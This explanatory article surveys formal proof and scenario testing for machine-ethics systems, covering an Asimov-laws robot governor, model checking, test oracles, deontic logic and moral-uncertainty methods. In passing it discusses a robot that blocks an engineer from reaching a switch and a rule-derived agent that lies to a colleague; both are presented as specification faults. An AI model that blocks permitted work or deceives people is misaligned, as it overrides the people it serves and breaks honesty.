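# Scenario Testing and Formal Proof for Machine-Ethics Systems

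## Two questions about a machine-ethics system

Machine ethics is the study of how computer systems can take right and wrong into account when they choose what to do. A machine-ethics system uses an explicit representation of right and wrong to choose among its possible actions or to filter some of them out. The component that does this, the ethical reasoner, takes in a situation, the available actions and a set of ethical rules, and returns the actions that the rules permit or rank highest. The rules may be principles, priorities among principles, or numbers that express how good or bad an outcome is. Developers have two main ways of checking such a system before anyone relies on it: formal proof, which examines every case in a mathematical model of the system, and scenario testing, which examines chosen cases one at a time.

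### A robot with three options

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a robot from their earlier work that shares a room with a person and some dangerous objects. When the person seems likely to walk into danger, planning software proposes points at which the robot could step in, a simulator predicts the outcome of each proposal, and an ethical reasoner compares them. As a test code, Dennis and Fisher chose Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics, which they concede have obvious shortcomings. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders, unless that would conflict with human safety. It must protect itself, unless that would conflict with either of the first two laws. The laws are useful here because they are ranked, so a lower one counts only when the higher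 ones leave a tie.

Suppose the person is walking towards a hot machine and has told the robot to stay where it is. The robot has three options.

| Option | Human safety | Obedience | Robot's own safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | Person reaches the machine | Obeys | Safe |
| Step in by the short route | Person stops in time | Disobeys | Passes close to the machine |
| Step in by the long route | Person stops in time | Disobeys | Safe |

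Human safety rules out staying put but does not favor either route. Both routes break the order, so obedience does not distinguish between them. The robot takes the long route because it is better for self-preservation.

### Implicit and explicit ethics

Many machines affect people's welfare without reasoning in this way. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher Moor distinguishes four kinds of agent. An ethical impact agent merely has ethical consequences, as a digital watch does if it gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design. For example, a cash machine must pay out the right amount, and a cockpit device must warn the pilot of a collision. An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, so it acts from ethical principles and not merely in accordance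 with them. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, and normal adult humans are the prime example.

A robot with a fixed reflex to block anyone within two metres of the hot machine would be an implicit ethical agent. The robot with the ranked list is a very simple explicit one. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, grants that the difference may sometimes be only a matter of degree. For anyone who has to check a system, the practical difference is that a person can read and dispute an explicit agent's rules separately from the code that applies them. Dennis and Fisher add that an explicitly ethical system cannot decide its own criteria for right and wrong, so whoever develops or deploys it is responsible for making sure that its reasoning is ethical.

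*Artificial Morality*, by Allen, Smit and Wallach, gave the field its usual way of classifying designs by where their rules come from. In a top-down design, people program in an ethical theory or code. In a bottom-up design, the system learns from data, such as cases that people have labelled, or rewards and penalties. Hybrid designs combine the two, though writers describe the combination differently. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, by Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), describes a hybrid agent as one that starts with rules or values and then modifies them. Dennis and Fisher have in mind a system that learns some of the inputs, such as how good or bad each outcome is, and then applies a fixed theory to them.

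The robot with Asimov's laws is top-down. If its developers instead trained it on thousands of cases in which people had marked the better option, it would be bottom-up. If it learned how dangerous each route was but kept the ranking as written, it would be a hybrid in Dennis and Fisher's sense. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) classified 48 systems and found that most were top-down, a little under a quarter were hybrid, and only about a tenth relied on learning techniques alone. The proportions may well have changed since.

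### Right rules and faithful robots

Software engineers use "verification" for checking whether the robot follows its ranked list of rules, and "validation" for checking whether that list is the one people wanted. Dennis, in *Evaluating Machine Ethics*, uses the engineers' slogan that verification means checking whether the developers built the system right, and validation means checking whether they built the right system. The robot can pass either check and fail the other.

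A program can misapply the right rules. Suppose everybody agrees on the ranking, but the programmer has swapped the last two comparisons, so the code checks self-preservation before obedience. In the situation above, the faulty robot takes the long route, just as a correct one would, because obedience doesn't favour either route. If the person instead says "come here by the short route", human safety still doesn't favour either route, but obedience favours the short one. A correct robot would take the short route, because obedience outranks self-preservation, but the faulty robot still takes the long one.

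Now suppose that the program is faultless and the person walking towards the machine is an engineer on her way to switch it off. Human safety comes first in the ranking, so the robot steps in front of her every time, whatever she orders. Moor raises this objection to Asimov's laws, arguing that a robot assistant "might interfere with many of our plans" because most plans carry some risk. A proof that the robot follows its ranking would succeed, but the engineer still couldn't reach the switch. Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that they showed the implementation followed the ranking but did not check whether the ranking matched the values of the people concerned.

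### How model checking works

Formal verification checks a system by mathematical proof or by exhaustive search against a property written in logic. Its most popular form is model checking, which needs a model and a property. The model consists of states and transitions. A state describes the system completely at one moment. For the robot, it records which option does better on each principle and which option, if any, the robot has selected. A transition is a possible step from one state to another. Here, the simulator delivers its predictions, and then the reasoner selects an option. The property is a precise statement that must hold in every execution.

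The algorithm begins at the starting state, follows every transition, and tests the property as it goes. If it runs out of new states without finding a violation, the property holds for the whole model. If it finds a violation, it reports the path that led there. A programmer can replay this path, called a counterexample, step by step to find the fault.

Dennis and Fisher report that the researchers tested the robot's ethical reasoner in isolation, giving it every possible combination of comparisons. Each comparison takes a pair of options and one principle, and either one option is better, the other is, or neither is. Two options give three comparisons, one per principle, and so 27 combinations. Three options give nine comparisons and 3⁹, or 19,683, combinations, which would be tedious for a person to work through but are easy for a computer.

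One of the properties they proved concerns the robot's own safety. Write A ≺₁ B for "A is preferable to B on human safety", and use ≺₂ for obedience and ≺₃ for the robot's safety. The property, in a slightly simplified form of the notation that Dennis uses, is

□ ( selected(A) ∧ B ≺₃ A → A ≺₂ B ∨ A ≺₁ B )

The box means "always", so whenever the robot selects an option that is less safe for itself than another, the selected option must do better on obedience or human safety.

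It is instructive to try this on the faulty program with the swapped comparisons. The program passes. It never gives up the robot's safety except for the sake of human safety, which the property allows. The fault appears only when someone writes the companion property for obedience:

□ ( selected(A) ∧ B ≺₂ A → A ≺₁ B )

A model checker testing this property would return a counterexample much like the case already described, in which the routes tie on human safety, the order is to use the short route, and the system selects the long one. So an exhaustive search covers every case in the model, but it checks only the properties that somebody thought to write down.

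Dennis also lists the property that the robot eventually selects one of its options, on the condition that the comparisons are transitive. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, there is no best option for the reasoner to return. A search over every combination will find such loops unless the developer excludes them.

Deductive proof reaches the same sort of conclusion by deriving the property from a logical description of the system, by hand or with a theorem prover, instead of stepping through states.

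### What a test needs

A test runs the system on a chosen input and compares what it does with what it should do. In specification-based testing, the test cases come from a statement of what the system should do, not from its code. *Software and systems engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-4, 2021), the international standard on test techniques, defines a test case as a set of preconditions, inputs and expected results. Their purpose is to generate evidence that the system meets its requirements or that it contains defects.

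One technique in the standard is equivalence partitioning, in which the tester groups inputs that the system should treat alike and then tests each group. The robot's ranked list suggests four groups: human safety decides, obedience decides after a tie, self-preservation decides after two ties, or everything ties. Testing one case from each group reduces 19,683 combinations to four tests, but it can miss a fault. If the case chosen for "obedience decides" is one in which the robot's own safety favours the same option, the program with the swapped comparisons gives the right answer and the tester does not find the fault.

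Every test also needs a way to decide whether the observed choice passes or fails, which testers call the test oracle. In the ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary, the expected result serves as the oracle, and it is based on the system's "specification or another source". Usually the source is the specification, so the tester uses the ranked list to determine what the robot ought to do and compares that with the observed choice.

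The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard and the machine-ethics literature use the word "scenario" differently. In the standard, scenario testing means exercising sequences of interactions between the system and other systems, including users. In machine ethics, a scenario is a description of a situation, the available actions and the expected choice, if there is one.

### Testing the rules themselves

Ordinary specification-based testing assumes that the specification is right, so when the robot's choice differs from the expected one, the tester looks for a fault in the program. This does not help the engineer on her way to the switch. A tester who derives the expected choice from the ranked list will conclude that the robot should block her, and when it does, the test will pass without showing whether the ranking is right.

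If the expected choice instead comes from outside the list, say from a shared judgement that a robot should let a competent engineer through, the test fails. The rules then need repair, since the program did exactly what they required. Machine ethics also uses scenarios to look for faults in the specification, and the case for combining scenarios with proof depends on this use. Software engineering allows for it too, since ISO/IEC/IEEE count a requirements document among the things that one can test. But a scenario that tests ethical rules depends entirely on the "other source" for its expected choice, so the result can be no better than the judgement behind that choice.

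A failure of this sort is also harder to diagnose than an ordinary one, because the fault may lie in the program, in the rules, or in the expected choice, which people may have judged hastily. A proof that the reasoner follows its rules eliminates the program as a cause, to the extent that the model is accurate.

### When nobody agrees on the answer

All of this assumes that a right answer exists, but for some inputs people do not agree on one. Charisi and colleagues define a dilemma, broadly, as a choice between two options that each violate at least one considered judgement, meaning a common-sense agreement about what is good or bad. The best-known example is the philosopher Philippa Foot's trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Dennis and Fisher point out that small changes in how one presents such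 a case produce large changes in how people see it, and that populations reach no general agreement on the answers. The robot would face a dilemma if two people walked towards two hot machines and it had time to stop only one person.

Ideally, verification would prove that the system always does the right thing, but in a dilemma people disagree about what that is. As Tolmeijer and colleagues observe, proof requires a correct and widely accepted specification. A developer can still prove, for instance, that the robot never selects an option when its ranking favours another, but this doesn't show that the ranking is right.

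Testing a machine-ethics system is difficult because it requires an oracle, a source of correct answers against which to check the system's decisions. Tolmeijer and colleagues consider three candidates and find problems with each. Ordinary people's opinions differ between cultures and, on questions such as euthanasia, within single nations. Even wide agreement is no guarantee of correctness, since many people once accepted slavery. Experts in ethics are sometimes deeply divided too. The law does not cover most everyday morality; lying is legal in most contexts, but nobody would tolerate a robot that lied all day. Because people disagree, Moor considers comparing a robot's decisions with theirs the weaker method and would rather have the robot give justifications that people can assess. People would then disagree about what makes a justification good, although they may find it easier to argue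 about reasons than about verdicts alone.

The practical significance of dilemmas is easy to exaggerate, as Tolmeijer and colleagues themselves say, because such choices are rare in ordinary life and both lay people and experts largely agree about adequate behaviour in many domains. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* recommends programmed ethics for contexts like these, where ethical questions have fairly uncontroversial answers. Even a real dilemma usually contains some options that everyone rejects. People may never agree on which of the two walkers the robot should stop, but they will agree that it should not stand still and let both of them burn themselves, and a tester can use that agreement as a partial oracle. Faulty rules can also come to light without a dilemma, as the engineer's case shows.

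Developers have so far done little checking of either sort. More than half of the publications surveyed by Tolmeijer and colleagues offered no evaluation of their system or only an informal one, such as a few worked examples. About half of the rest used tests, and the others used proofs. Dennis notes that the field still has few standard examples, no widely accepted benchmarks and no standard list of properties, which makes it hard to compare claims that different systems reason ethically.

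## The case for proof

Society already expects the makers of systems that can kill people when they fail to check them to a high standard, preferably by formal verification. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues argue that the same standard should apply to "ethically-critical" systems, meaning those that could damage any ethical value that matters to the community they serve. These values include safety, which the existing standard already covers, as well as privacy, dignity and free will. Since a society judges itself and others by its ethical principles, Bremner and colleagues think developers should check how a robot handles these other values as carefully as they check its safety.

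Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, make the same argument but limit it to systems that could seriously harm such a value. The limit is sensible, since few people would require proof for a robot that sometimes interrupts a conversation. But the comparison with safety engineering shows only that the checking should be strict. Whether strict checking requires proof depends on how many cases the rules can produce and whether the rules are in a form that allows proofs.

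### Too many cases to sample

Human well-being is too hard to capture in a function that a machine could simply maximise, so developers write sets of rules instead. Dennis and Fisher point out that these quickly become complicated. Their example is a care robot, built by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, that chooses among six actions, such as charging itself or reminding a patient to take medication. It compares actions on eight features, including harm and respect for autonomy, and even in this fairly simple case the rules divide the possible comparisons into 13 regions. If the robot recorded only which of two actions did better on each feature, or that they tied, each of the 15 pairs of actions could compare in 3⁸, or 6,561, ways. Dennis and Fisher see room for error both in coding such rules and in making them reflect people's values.

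A sample of cases can easily miss a coding error. The faulty program in the hot-machine example checks the robot's own safety before obedience. With two options and three laws, there are 27 combinations of comparisons, and the fault changes the robot's choice in only two of them. In both, the options tie on human safety, and one is better for obedience while the other is better for the robot. Ten tests drawn at random would miss both combinations almost half the time. A competent tester would choose cases deliberately but would still have to guess where a fault might lie, which an exhaustive search avoids by checking all 27 combinations.

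The rules must also suit the search. An earlier version of the Asimov robot combined its predictions into a single score for each action. Bremner and colleagues dropped this approach, partly because people found such decisions hard to follow and partly because arbitrary numbers can make the search space infinite. In the newer version, the ethical reasoner uses only which of two options does better on each law, so it has a finite number of possible inputs. The reasoner is also a separate module, so researchers can verify it without the rest of the robot's software.

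Engineers call a module of this kind a governor. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, observe that without verification nobody can be sure that a governor takes the most ethical option. The argument has supporters beyond the people who built these robots. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), which presents a framework for automating such reasoning, calls the case for formal verification in machine ethics compelling.

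### The Asimov governor

Bremner and colleagues built their system with two small humanoid robots in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena. One robot played the person and walked towards its goal without any ethical reasoning. The other carried the governor. Its ordinary controller proposed tasks, each a place to walk to. The planner added three points where the robot could step in, but only if the simulator predicted that every proposed task would leave the "person" too close to danger.

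The governor compared tasks by the person's distance from danger for the first law, the robot's distance from its assigned destination for the second, and the robot's own distance from danger for the third. On each measure it treated all tasks that were good enough as equal. If two tasks tied on all three laws, the governor applied a supplementary rule. When the person was close to danger, it chose the task with the shorter walk, since a walking robot may fall over. Otherwise it chose the task that gave the robot more time to wait at the meeting point, in case the simulator had misjudged the timing.

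Five experiments showed the robot behaving as intended. For example, it walked towards a dangerous object when ordered to, but delayed obeying the same order when the "person" was heading for danger. Each experiment covered one situation. For the proof, the researchers replaced the simulator and the arena with an artificial environment that supplied the combinations of comparisons. A program automatically translated the governor's code into the model. The team had earlier verified a separately written version, and its results differed markedly from those of the experiments.

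The property for the third law, which appeared in simplified form earlier, reads in full:

□ ( B(current(t₁)) ∧ P(t₂ ≺₃ t₁) → P(t₁ ≺₂ t₂) ∨ P(t₁ ≺₁ t₂) )

B means that the governor believes something, and P means that a calculation's result is available to it. The requirement is otherwise unchanged, so the robot may still give up its own safety only for obedience or human safety. The researchers also proved the companion property for obedience and one for the first law, under which the governor must never select a task when another is better for human safety.

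B and P matter because they restrict the claim to the governor's information. If the simulator miscalculates a distance, the robot may do the wrong thing without breaking any of these properties. Bremner and colleagues accept this, writing that one can't show that an agent always does the right thing in an unpredictable world, but can show that "its actions are taken for the right reasons".

Properties are easy to get wrong. The article prints the third-law formula with human danger and robot danger swapped, although the explanation beside it is correct and Dennis later gives the right formula. A correct governor would pass the misprinted version trivially, because that version applies only when the governor selects a task that is worse for human safety, which a correct governor never does.

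### Counting the cases

The earlier calculation, which Bremner and colleagues do not spell out, gives 27 combinations of comparisons for two tasks and 19,683 for three. The governor's belief about whether the person is close to danger and the two supplementary rules add further cases.

Searching the combinations was much slower than listing them, because the model checker handles large searches poorly and had to work through the governor's reasoning step by step for each combination.

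| Tasks | Combinations supplied | States in the model | Time per law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | All | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three | All | Unknown | Stopped after a week |
| Three | Only those with consistent preferences | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

The researchers consider three tasks enough because the planner adds three when it intervenes. But it adds them to the tasks the controller has already proposed, and the governor was comparing five when the robot saved the "person" in the experiments. Five tasks make ten pairs and 3³⁰ combinations (about 206 trillion), too many for this kind of search to finish.

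The governor selects a task only if it beats every other task, and whether one task beats another depends only on those two. Anything the two-task search establishes about a selected task and its rival therefore holds for any number of rivals, as long as the code makes every comparison. This means the three laws can be checked without the long search. At its strongest, the argument from numbers supports combining search with deduction, because brute-force search becomes too slow almost as soon as sampling becomes inadequate.

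### When no task wins

The deduction does not cover one important property, that the governor eventually selects some task. A governor that never selected anything would satisfy the other three properties, because each only restricts what it may select.

The researchers' attempt to prove this property for three tasks with unrestricted inputs quickly failed. Such inputs include loops in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the governor then selects nothing.

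Real distances can't behave like this. If task A keeps the person further from danger than task B does, and B further than C, then A keeps the person further from danger than C, so the preferences are transitive. The researchers added this assumption for each measure. They also assumed that the overall ranking was transitive and never preferred both A to B and B to A. With these assumptions, the search confirmed after about three days that the governor always selects a task.

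The assumption about the overall ranking is not redundant. For example, a programmer might decide to count differences of less than a metre as ties.

| Task | Person's distance from danger | Robot's distance from where it was told to go |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 m | 5 m |
| B | 1.8 m | 1 m |
| C | 2.4 m | 3 m |

Task A beats task B on human safety by 1.2 metres. B and C tie on human safety, and B wins on obedience. C and A also tie on human safety, and C wins on obedience. So A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This loop arises only when the ranking combines the two laws, and it would leave the robot with three usable tasks and none selected.

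The actual governor avoids this because it uses a fixed threshold. Tasks on the good side of the threshold all tie, and the governor ranks the rest by their distance from it. Ties are then transitive, as preferences are, so if A ties with B and B with C, A ties with C. There are then 13 ways to rank three tasks under one law: six with no ties, six with two tasks tied, and one with all three tied. Three laws give 13³ = 2,197 combinations, about 11 per cent of the 19,683. If only the strict preferences had to be transitive, there would be 19 ways per law and 6,859 combinations, including the one in the table.

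The failed proof seems to be the project's best evidence for the value of proof. It showed that the governor relied on transitive preferences, which none of the five experiments would have revealed because real distances made the preferences transitive every time. A programmer who later wants to change how ties work now has a reason to be careful. Bremner and colleagues concede that nothing guarantees that such assumptions are correct. They offer informal proofs for their own comparisons and suggest a monitor to detect violations while the robot is running. After a violation, the system would be operating in an unverified state.

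### Proving things about conflicting rules

The Asimov proof concerns a system that chooses from a list of actions. Bonnet, Mermet and Simon (2017), in *Vérification formelle du respect de valeurs morales dans les SMA* (formal verification of respect for moral values in multi-agent systems), criticise earlier work by Dennis, Fisher and Winfield because it considers ethics only when the system faces such a choice. They want to verify rules about how an agent behaves in general. This is difficult because verification tools check whether a property always holds, and moral rules often can't all hold at once. In one of their examples, a driverless car on an icy motorway must break one of two rules: prudence, which forbids exceeding 30 km/h on ice, or respect for other drivers, which forbids going below 80 km/h on a motorway.

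Their solution is to build the ranking into the rules. The higher-ranked rule must hold whenever it applies. The lower-ranked rule must hold whenever the higher one does not apply. If both apply and some choice satisfies both, the agent must make such a choice. The resulting properties can hold all the time.

They apply this to an agent that controls a traffic light at a crossroads. Prudence requires that its light not be green while the other road's light is green or amber. Urgency requires that its light always be green, because its road has priority. If prudence ranks higher, the two rules together require the agent's light to be amber or red while the other light is green or amber, and green otherwise.

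In a second example, three agents arrange a meeting. Agent C rejects the date that A proposed and must give a reason. C has a rule against hurting the others and a lower-ranked rule to be honest. There are four possible reasons: C has a date with A's wife, C is ill, A runs meetings badly, or C has crashed a car borrowed from B. The first and third would hurt A, and the fourth would hurt B. Bonnet and colleagues derive what C may tell A from the ranking of the rules.

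| True reason | What C may tell A |
|---|---|
| Date with A's wife | Illness or the car |
| Illness | Illness |
| A runs meetings badly | Illness or the car |
| Crashed B's car | The car |

They describe the result as an agent that would rather lie than hurt someone, but tells the truth when it can. They work out only the answers to A and note that similar formulas apply to B. Those formulas lead to an awkward outcome. C must lie to A but tell B about the date with A's wife, because the news does not hurt B and honesty therefore requires C to share it. A proof that C obeys its rules would still succeed. Deriving the consequences of rules can help people notice what they have asked for, but someone still has to look at the outcome and object.

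The paper derives these requirements but does not report a proof for a complete agent. The plan is to use a theorem prover, which would avoid searching through every state by splitting the proof into small independent parts. The drawback is that a failed proof attempt doesn't show whether the agent broke the rule or the prover was unable to find a proof that exists. A model checker, by contrast, supplies a counterexample when it finds a violation.

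### Obligations as part of the logic

Temporal logic, the kind used for the Asimov governor, describes what always or eventually happens. It has no symbol for what ought to happen. Deontic logic supplies operators for obligation, permission and prohibition, and researchers often combine it with temporal logic so that they can state duties that last. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026), which applies the combination to research on people's financial data, sets out the basic equivalence

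F(φ) ≡ O(¬φ)

where F means "forbidden" and O "obligatory". To forbid sharing a record, for instance, is to require that nobody share it.

Priya and Rao used such a logic in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics* (2025). According to Drechsler and Plump's *Formal Raising* (2026), Priya and Rao wrote requirements such as fairness and explainability as formulas, then used automated theorem proving to evaluate them on COMPAS, which estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and on a system that predicted loan outcomes. Neither is a machine-ethics system in the sense used here, because neither chooses by consulting principles of right and wrong. The ethics is in the requirements that people check the systems against. This approach makes proof applicable to considerably more systems, but it also removes one of proof's attractions, because these systems contain no explicit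 ethical rules for a person to read and dispute.

Work on autonomous vehicles and aircraft is closer to the Asimov governor. In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, Ghosh and Smith (2025) automatically build a model from a system's obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions and query it with a model checker. They use computation tree logic, which can express questions about some possible future as well as about all of them. One could ask, for example, whether a drone that has just lost an engine can still avoid every forbidden action. The paper reports a prototype and experiments on whether the computation is feasible. Their 2026 chapter, *Model Abstractions for Verification of Ethical Autonomous System*, adds changing surroundings and several interacting agents, and Drechsler and Plump report that it demonstrates the method on an unmanned aircraft.

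Deontic logic can also reveal faults in the rules themselves. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer, 2020) formalised rules from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Intel's proposal for how self-driving cars should behave, and derived undesirable consequences from them. These consequences follow from what the rules require, even if no car breaks them.

### Testing a theory with a theorem

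A proof can even examine a whole method of making ethical decisions. Dennis gives the example of fanaticism, a problem that arises when a machine uses several ethical theories because people disagree about which is right. The machine gives each theory a credence, a number between 0 and 1 for how much support the theory has, and each action gets a score under each theory. The best-known way to combine them, maximising expected choiceworthiness, multiplies each score by the theory's credence and adds up the results. This method is fanatical if a theory with very little credence can determine the choice because its scores are enormous.

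*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a firefighting robot that has time to help in only one of two rooms. The right room contains one collapsed person. The left room has four registered residents, who have a 50 per cent chance of still being inside. A utilitarian theory favours the left room because it counts expected lives, while a deontological theory favours the right one because it treats saving a person in immediate danger as an absolute duty.

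| | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | 0.99 | −1 | −2 |
| Deontological score | 0.01 | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Weighted sum | | −100.99 | −11.98 |

Higher scores are better, so the robot goes right, even though the theory with 99 per cent of the credence favours the left. With these scores, it would go right even if the deontological theory had a credence of only one in 9,000. A theory can decide the choice however small its credence, if its scores are large enough. Szabo and colleagues define degrees of fanaticism mathematically and prove that this method is fanatical to the maximum degree.

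They also prove that their alternative, Highest Median, is not fanatical at all. It gives each action its median score, weighting each theory by its credence. In the example, the median scores are the utilitarian ones, −1 and −2, so the robot goes left. Another of their methods, which discards extreme scores before averaging, avoids the worst degree of fanaticism.

These theorems cover any set of scores, which no list of scenarios could do, and they don't require agreement about which room is right. But they rely on the assumption that scores from different theories share a scale, and on the judgement that fanaticism is a fault. Szabo and colleagues defend this judgement on democratic grounds, since a society is unlikely to accept machines that may ignore views most of its members hold. The opposite worry is also reasonable, because Highest Median will choose an action that one theory regards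 as an atrocity if another theory with 51 per cent of the credence slightly prefers it. A proof can establish which of these faults a method has, but people have to decide which fault is more acceptable.

### What the Asimov proof took as given

Drechsler and Plump note that a formal guarantee is relative to the chosen specification and the model of the world. In the Asimov project, the specification includes the thresholds as well as the three laws, and Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's ethical behaviour depends on both. In four of their five experiments, a task counted as safe enough for the "person" if it kept them at least 1.5 metres from danger. If the threshold were ten centimetres, the governor would rate stopping someone at the door and stopping them just that far from the hot machine as equally safe for that person, and would choose between the two based on obedience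 or the robot's own safety. The model checker would still receive the same combinations and return the same result, because its input does not include the distances.

The proof also took Asimov's laws as given. Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that the researchers had not validated the laws against the stakeholders' values.

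## The case for testing

A test runs the assembled robot, so it exercises the threshold, the simulator and the motors as well as the rules. If the researchers had set the Asimov governor's safety threshold at ten centimetres, the proof would still have succeeded, but an experiment in the arena could have exposed the mistake, because someone would have seen the robot stand by while the "person" walked almost up to the danger. Tests can also cover situations missing from any formal model, and people find it easier to judge what a robot did than a formula.

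### Parts that a proof takes for granted

An ethical reasoner gets its information from other software. Charisi and colleagues describe one that has a ranked list of principles, such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property", and picks the action that is least unethical by that list. Other components determine which actions would breach which principles. Software must first turn continuous sensor readings into statements a reasoner can use, such as "a person is near the machine". A proof about the reasoner assumes that the information it receives is correct. If the camera software misses the person, the reasoner will apply its ranking correctly, but as if no one were there.

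Perception software makes mistakes with ethical consequences. *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which the pedestrian-detection models used in self-driving cars had an average failure rate 20.14 per cent higher for children than for adults. A car with correct rules about equal treatment could still treat children worse, and a proof about those rules would not reveal the problem.

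Testing can also cover components that nobody outside the supplier can inspect. In this approach, called black-box testing, the tester only needs to control what the system receives and observe what it does. Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues, in *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, see this as a benefit for people with little power to scrutinise a system's design, because they could test the finished product against their own concerns.

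A real test environment also contains things that nobody thought to model. The model of the Asimov governor had no slippery floor, second person or misheard order, but a real room may have all three. A simulated room has only what its programmers put there. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) similarly reports that most of the driving-scenario generators it covers neglect the variety of vulnerable road users, such as jaywalking pedestrians, and so risk producing test suites that are technically diverse but ethically incomplete. This advantage over a formal model is therefore greatest for physical tests, which are also the slowest and most expensive.

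### Judging cases and judging formulas

Most patients or pedestrians could watch a car block an ambulance and say whether it should have moved, even though few could say whether a formula in temporal logic expresses what they want. Dennis and Fisher, who favour proof, accept that a system may misrepresent people's values even after those people have approved it.

Experts struggle with formal rules too. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a tool for checking social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules. Its developers asked eight people to write such rules in a formal language. Two were engineers, and the others worked in ethics, law, philosophy, psychology, safety analysis and medicine. The group wrote 233 rules, found 40 problems of form in them, and considered the work challenging and time-consuming. Part of the difficulty was that the tool's first version did not catch slips such as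 undefined events, so better software might make the task easier.

Rules can also be difficult to read. For *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), researchers asked academic experts to review the rules of an assistive-care robot. One rule covers how the robot greets a person and respects their privacy preferences at the start of a training session. One expert thought that the rule reflected a legal requirement and did not promote autonomy, two thought that it protected autonomy, and another suggested refining it with two complementary rules. They disagreed about the rule's purpose but might well have agreed about how the robot should greet any particular person.

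There is some evidence that people who disagree about theory can agree about cases. *Morality on the road* (Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues, 2025) used descriptions of low-stakes traffic situations instead of trolley problems. In AlphaGalileo's press release about the research, *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions*, co-author Veljko Dubljević says utilarians, deontologists and virtue ethicists all reached the same conclusions about driving. But this agreement is among philosophers and concerns everyday driving, so it may not extend to the public or to harder cases.

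A user study in *AutoMT* (2025) gives more reason for caution. A concrete case is easier to understand than a formula, but people may still disagree about it. AutoMT is a program that changes a driving scene and checks whether a self-driving car responds as it should, for example by slowing down in snow. Its verdicts matched people's judgements in 66.2 per cent of cases, but about half would have matched by chance, given how often each side reported a violation. People did not agree much with one another either, scoring 0.25 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These were questions about safety, and there is little reason to expect more agreement about ethics.

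### The King's College London framework

Akintunde and colleagues at King's College London propose a loop that uses people's judgements of cases to improve the standard against which a system is tested.

1. The tester chooses an ethical model, which gives values to actions or outcomes.
2. A generator uses the model to produce scenarios, especially ones in which principles conflict.
3. The system under test runs through the scenarios while software records what it perceives and does.
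4. A program called the conformance analyser compares each record with the ethical model and decides whether the system has passed or failed.
5. Stakeholders review a selection of the passes and failures and mark any verdict they disagree with.
6. A learning program adjusts the ethical model to fit their objections, and the loop starts again.

Akintunde and colleagues call each rejected verdict a counterexample. Unlike a model checker's counterexample, it shows that the ethical model's verdict was wrong, regardless of what the system did.

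The loop ends when the stakeholders accept all the verdicts, even if the system fails. Suppose a car blocks an ambulance in 40 of 100 scenarios, the analyser marks all 40 as failures, and the stakeholders agree with every verdict. The loop is then finished, although the car is unfit for the road. In engineers' terms, the loop has validated the ethical model, which gives the stakeholders a test oracle they trust. Developers can then test the car against the model to find out whether their repairs work.

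The stakeholders' agreement covers only the cases they have seen. Akintunde and colleagues therefore want the selection to represent the system's behaviour as a whole, though they leave open how to achieve this. They do not try to settle disagreements between stakeholders. An ambulance crew and a cyclists' association could each run the loop and end up with different ethical models, and they could then negotiate over the specific scenarios on which the models differ.

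Akintunde and colleagues call all this an "initial proposal". They reported no results and were still developing a simulator in which to run scenarios and show them to stakeholders. The framework was still ongoing work when one of them, Mousavi, presented it in March 2023 in *Testing Ethical Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, and no implementation of the whole loop seems to have appeared since. Nobody yet knows whether stakeholders would stop finding verdicts to reject after a reasonable number of rounds.

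### Three definitions of a pass

The conformance analyser needs a precise definition of a pass. Akintunde and colleagues offer a template for each of three families of ethical theory. In deontological theories, whether an action is right depends on whether it follows moral rules. In consequentialist theories, it depends on the action's effects. In virtue ethics, it depends on how a person of good character would behave, and the template uses an imaginary "robotic saint".

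| Theory | What the tester supplies | What the tester observes | Condition for a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | A value for each action | The last action | Value of ideal action − value of observed action ≤ ε |
| Consequentialist | A value for each action in its surroundings | The sequence of actions | Value of ideal sequence − value of observed sequence ≤ ε |
| Virtue | Examples of the saint's behaviour | A set of the system's behaviours | Each behaviour of the system is within ε of one of the saint's, and vice versa |

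The tolerance, ε, is how far the system may fall short of the ideal and still pass. The simplest deontological scale has three values, forbidden, neutral and obligatory, each one unit from the next. A system that has an obligation must fulfil it if ε = 0, but may do something neutral instead if ε = 1.

Without the "vice versa" in the virtue template, a car tested only on an empty motorway could pass by driving as the saint would there, although the saint's record also includes giving way to ambulances. The published formula mistakenly states one half of the condition twice, but the explanation beside it gives both. A second virtue test checks whether the system's behaviour becomes more like the saint's over longer runs.

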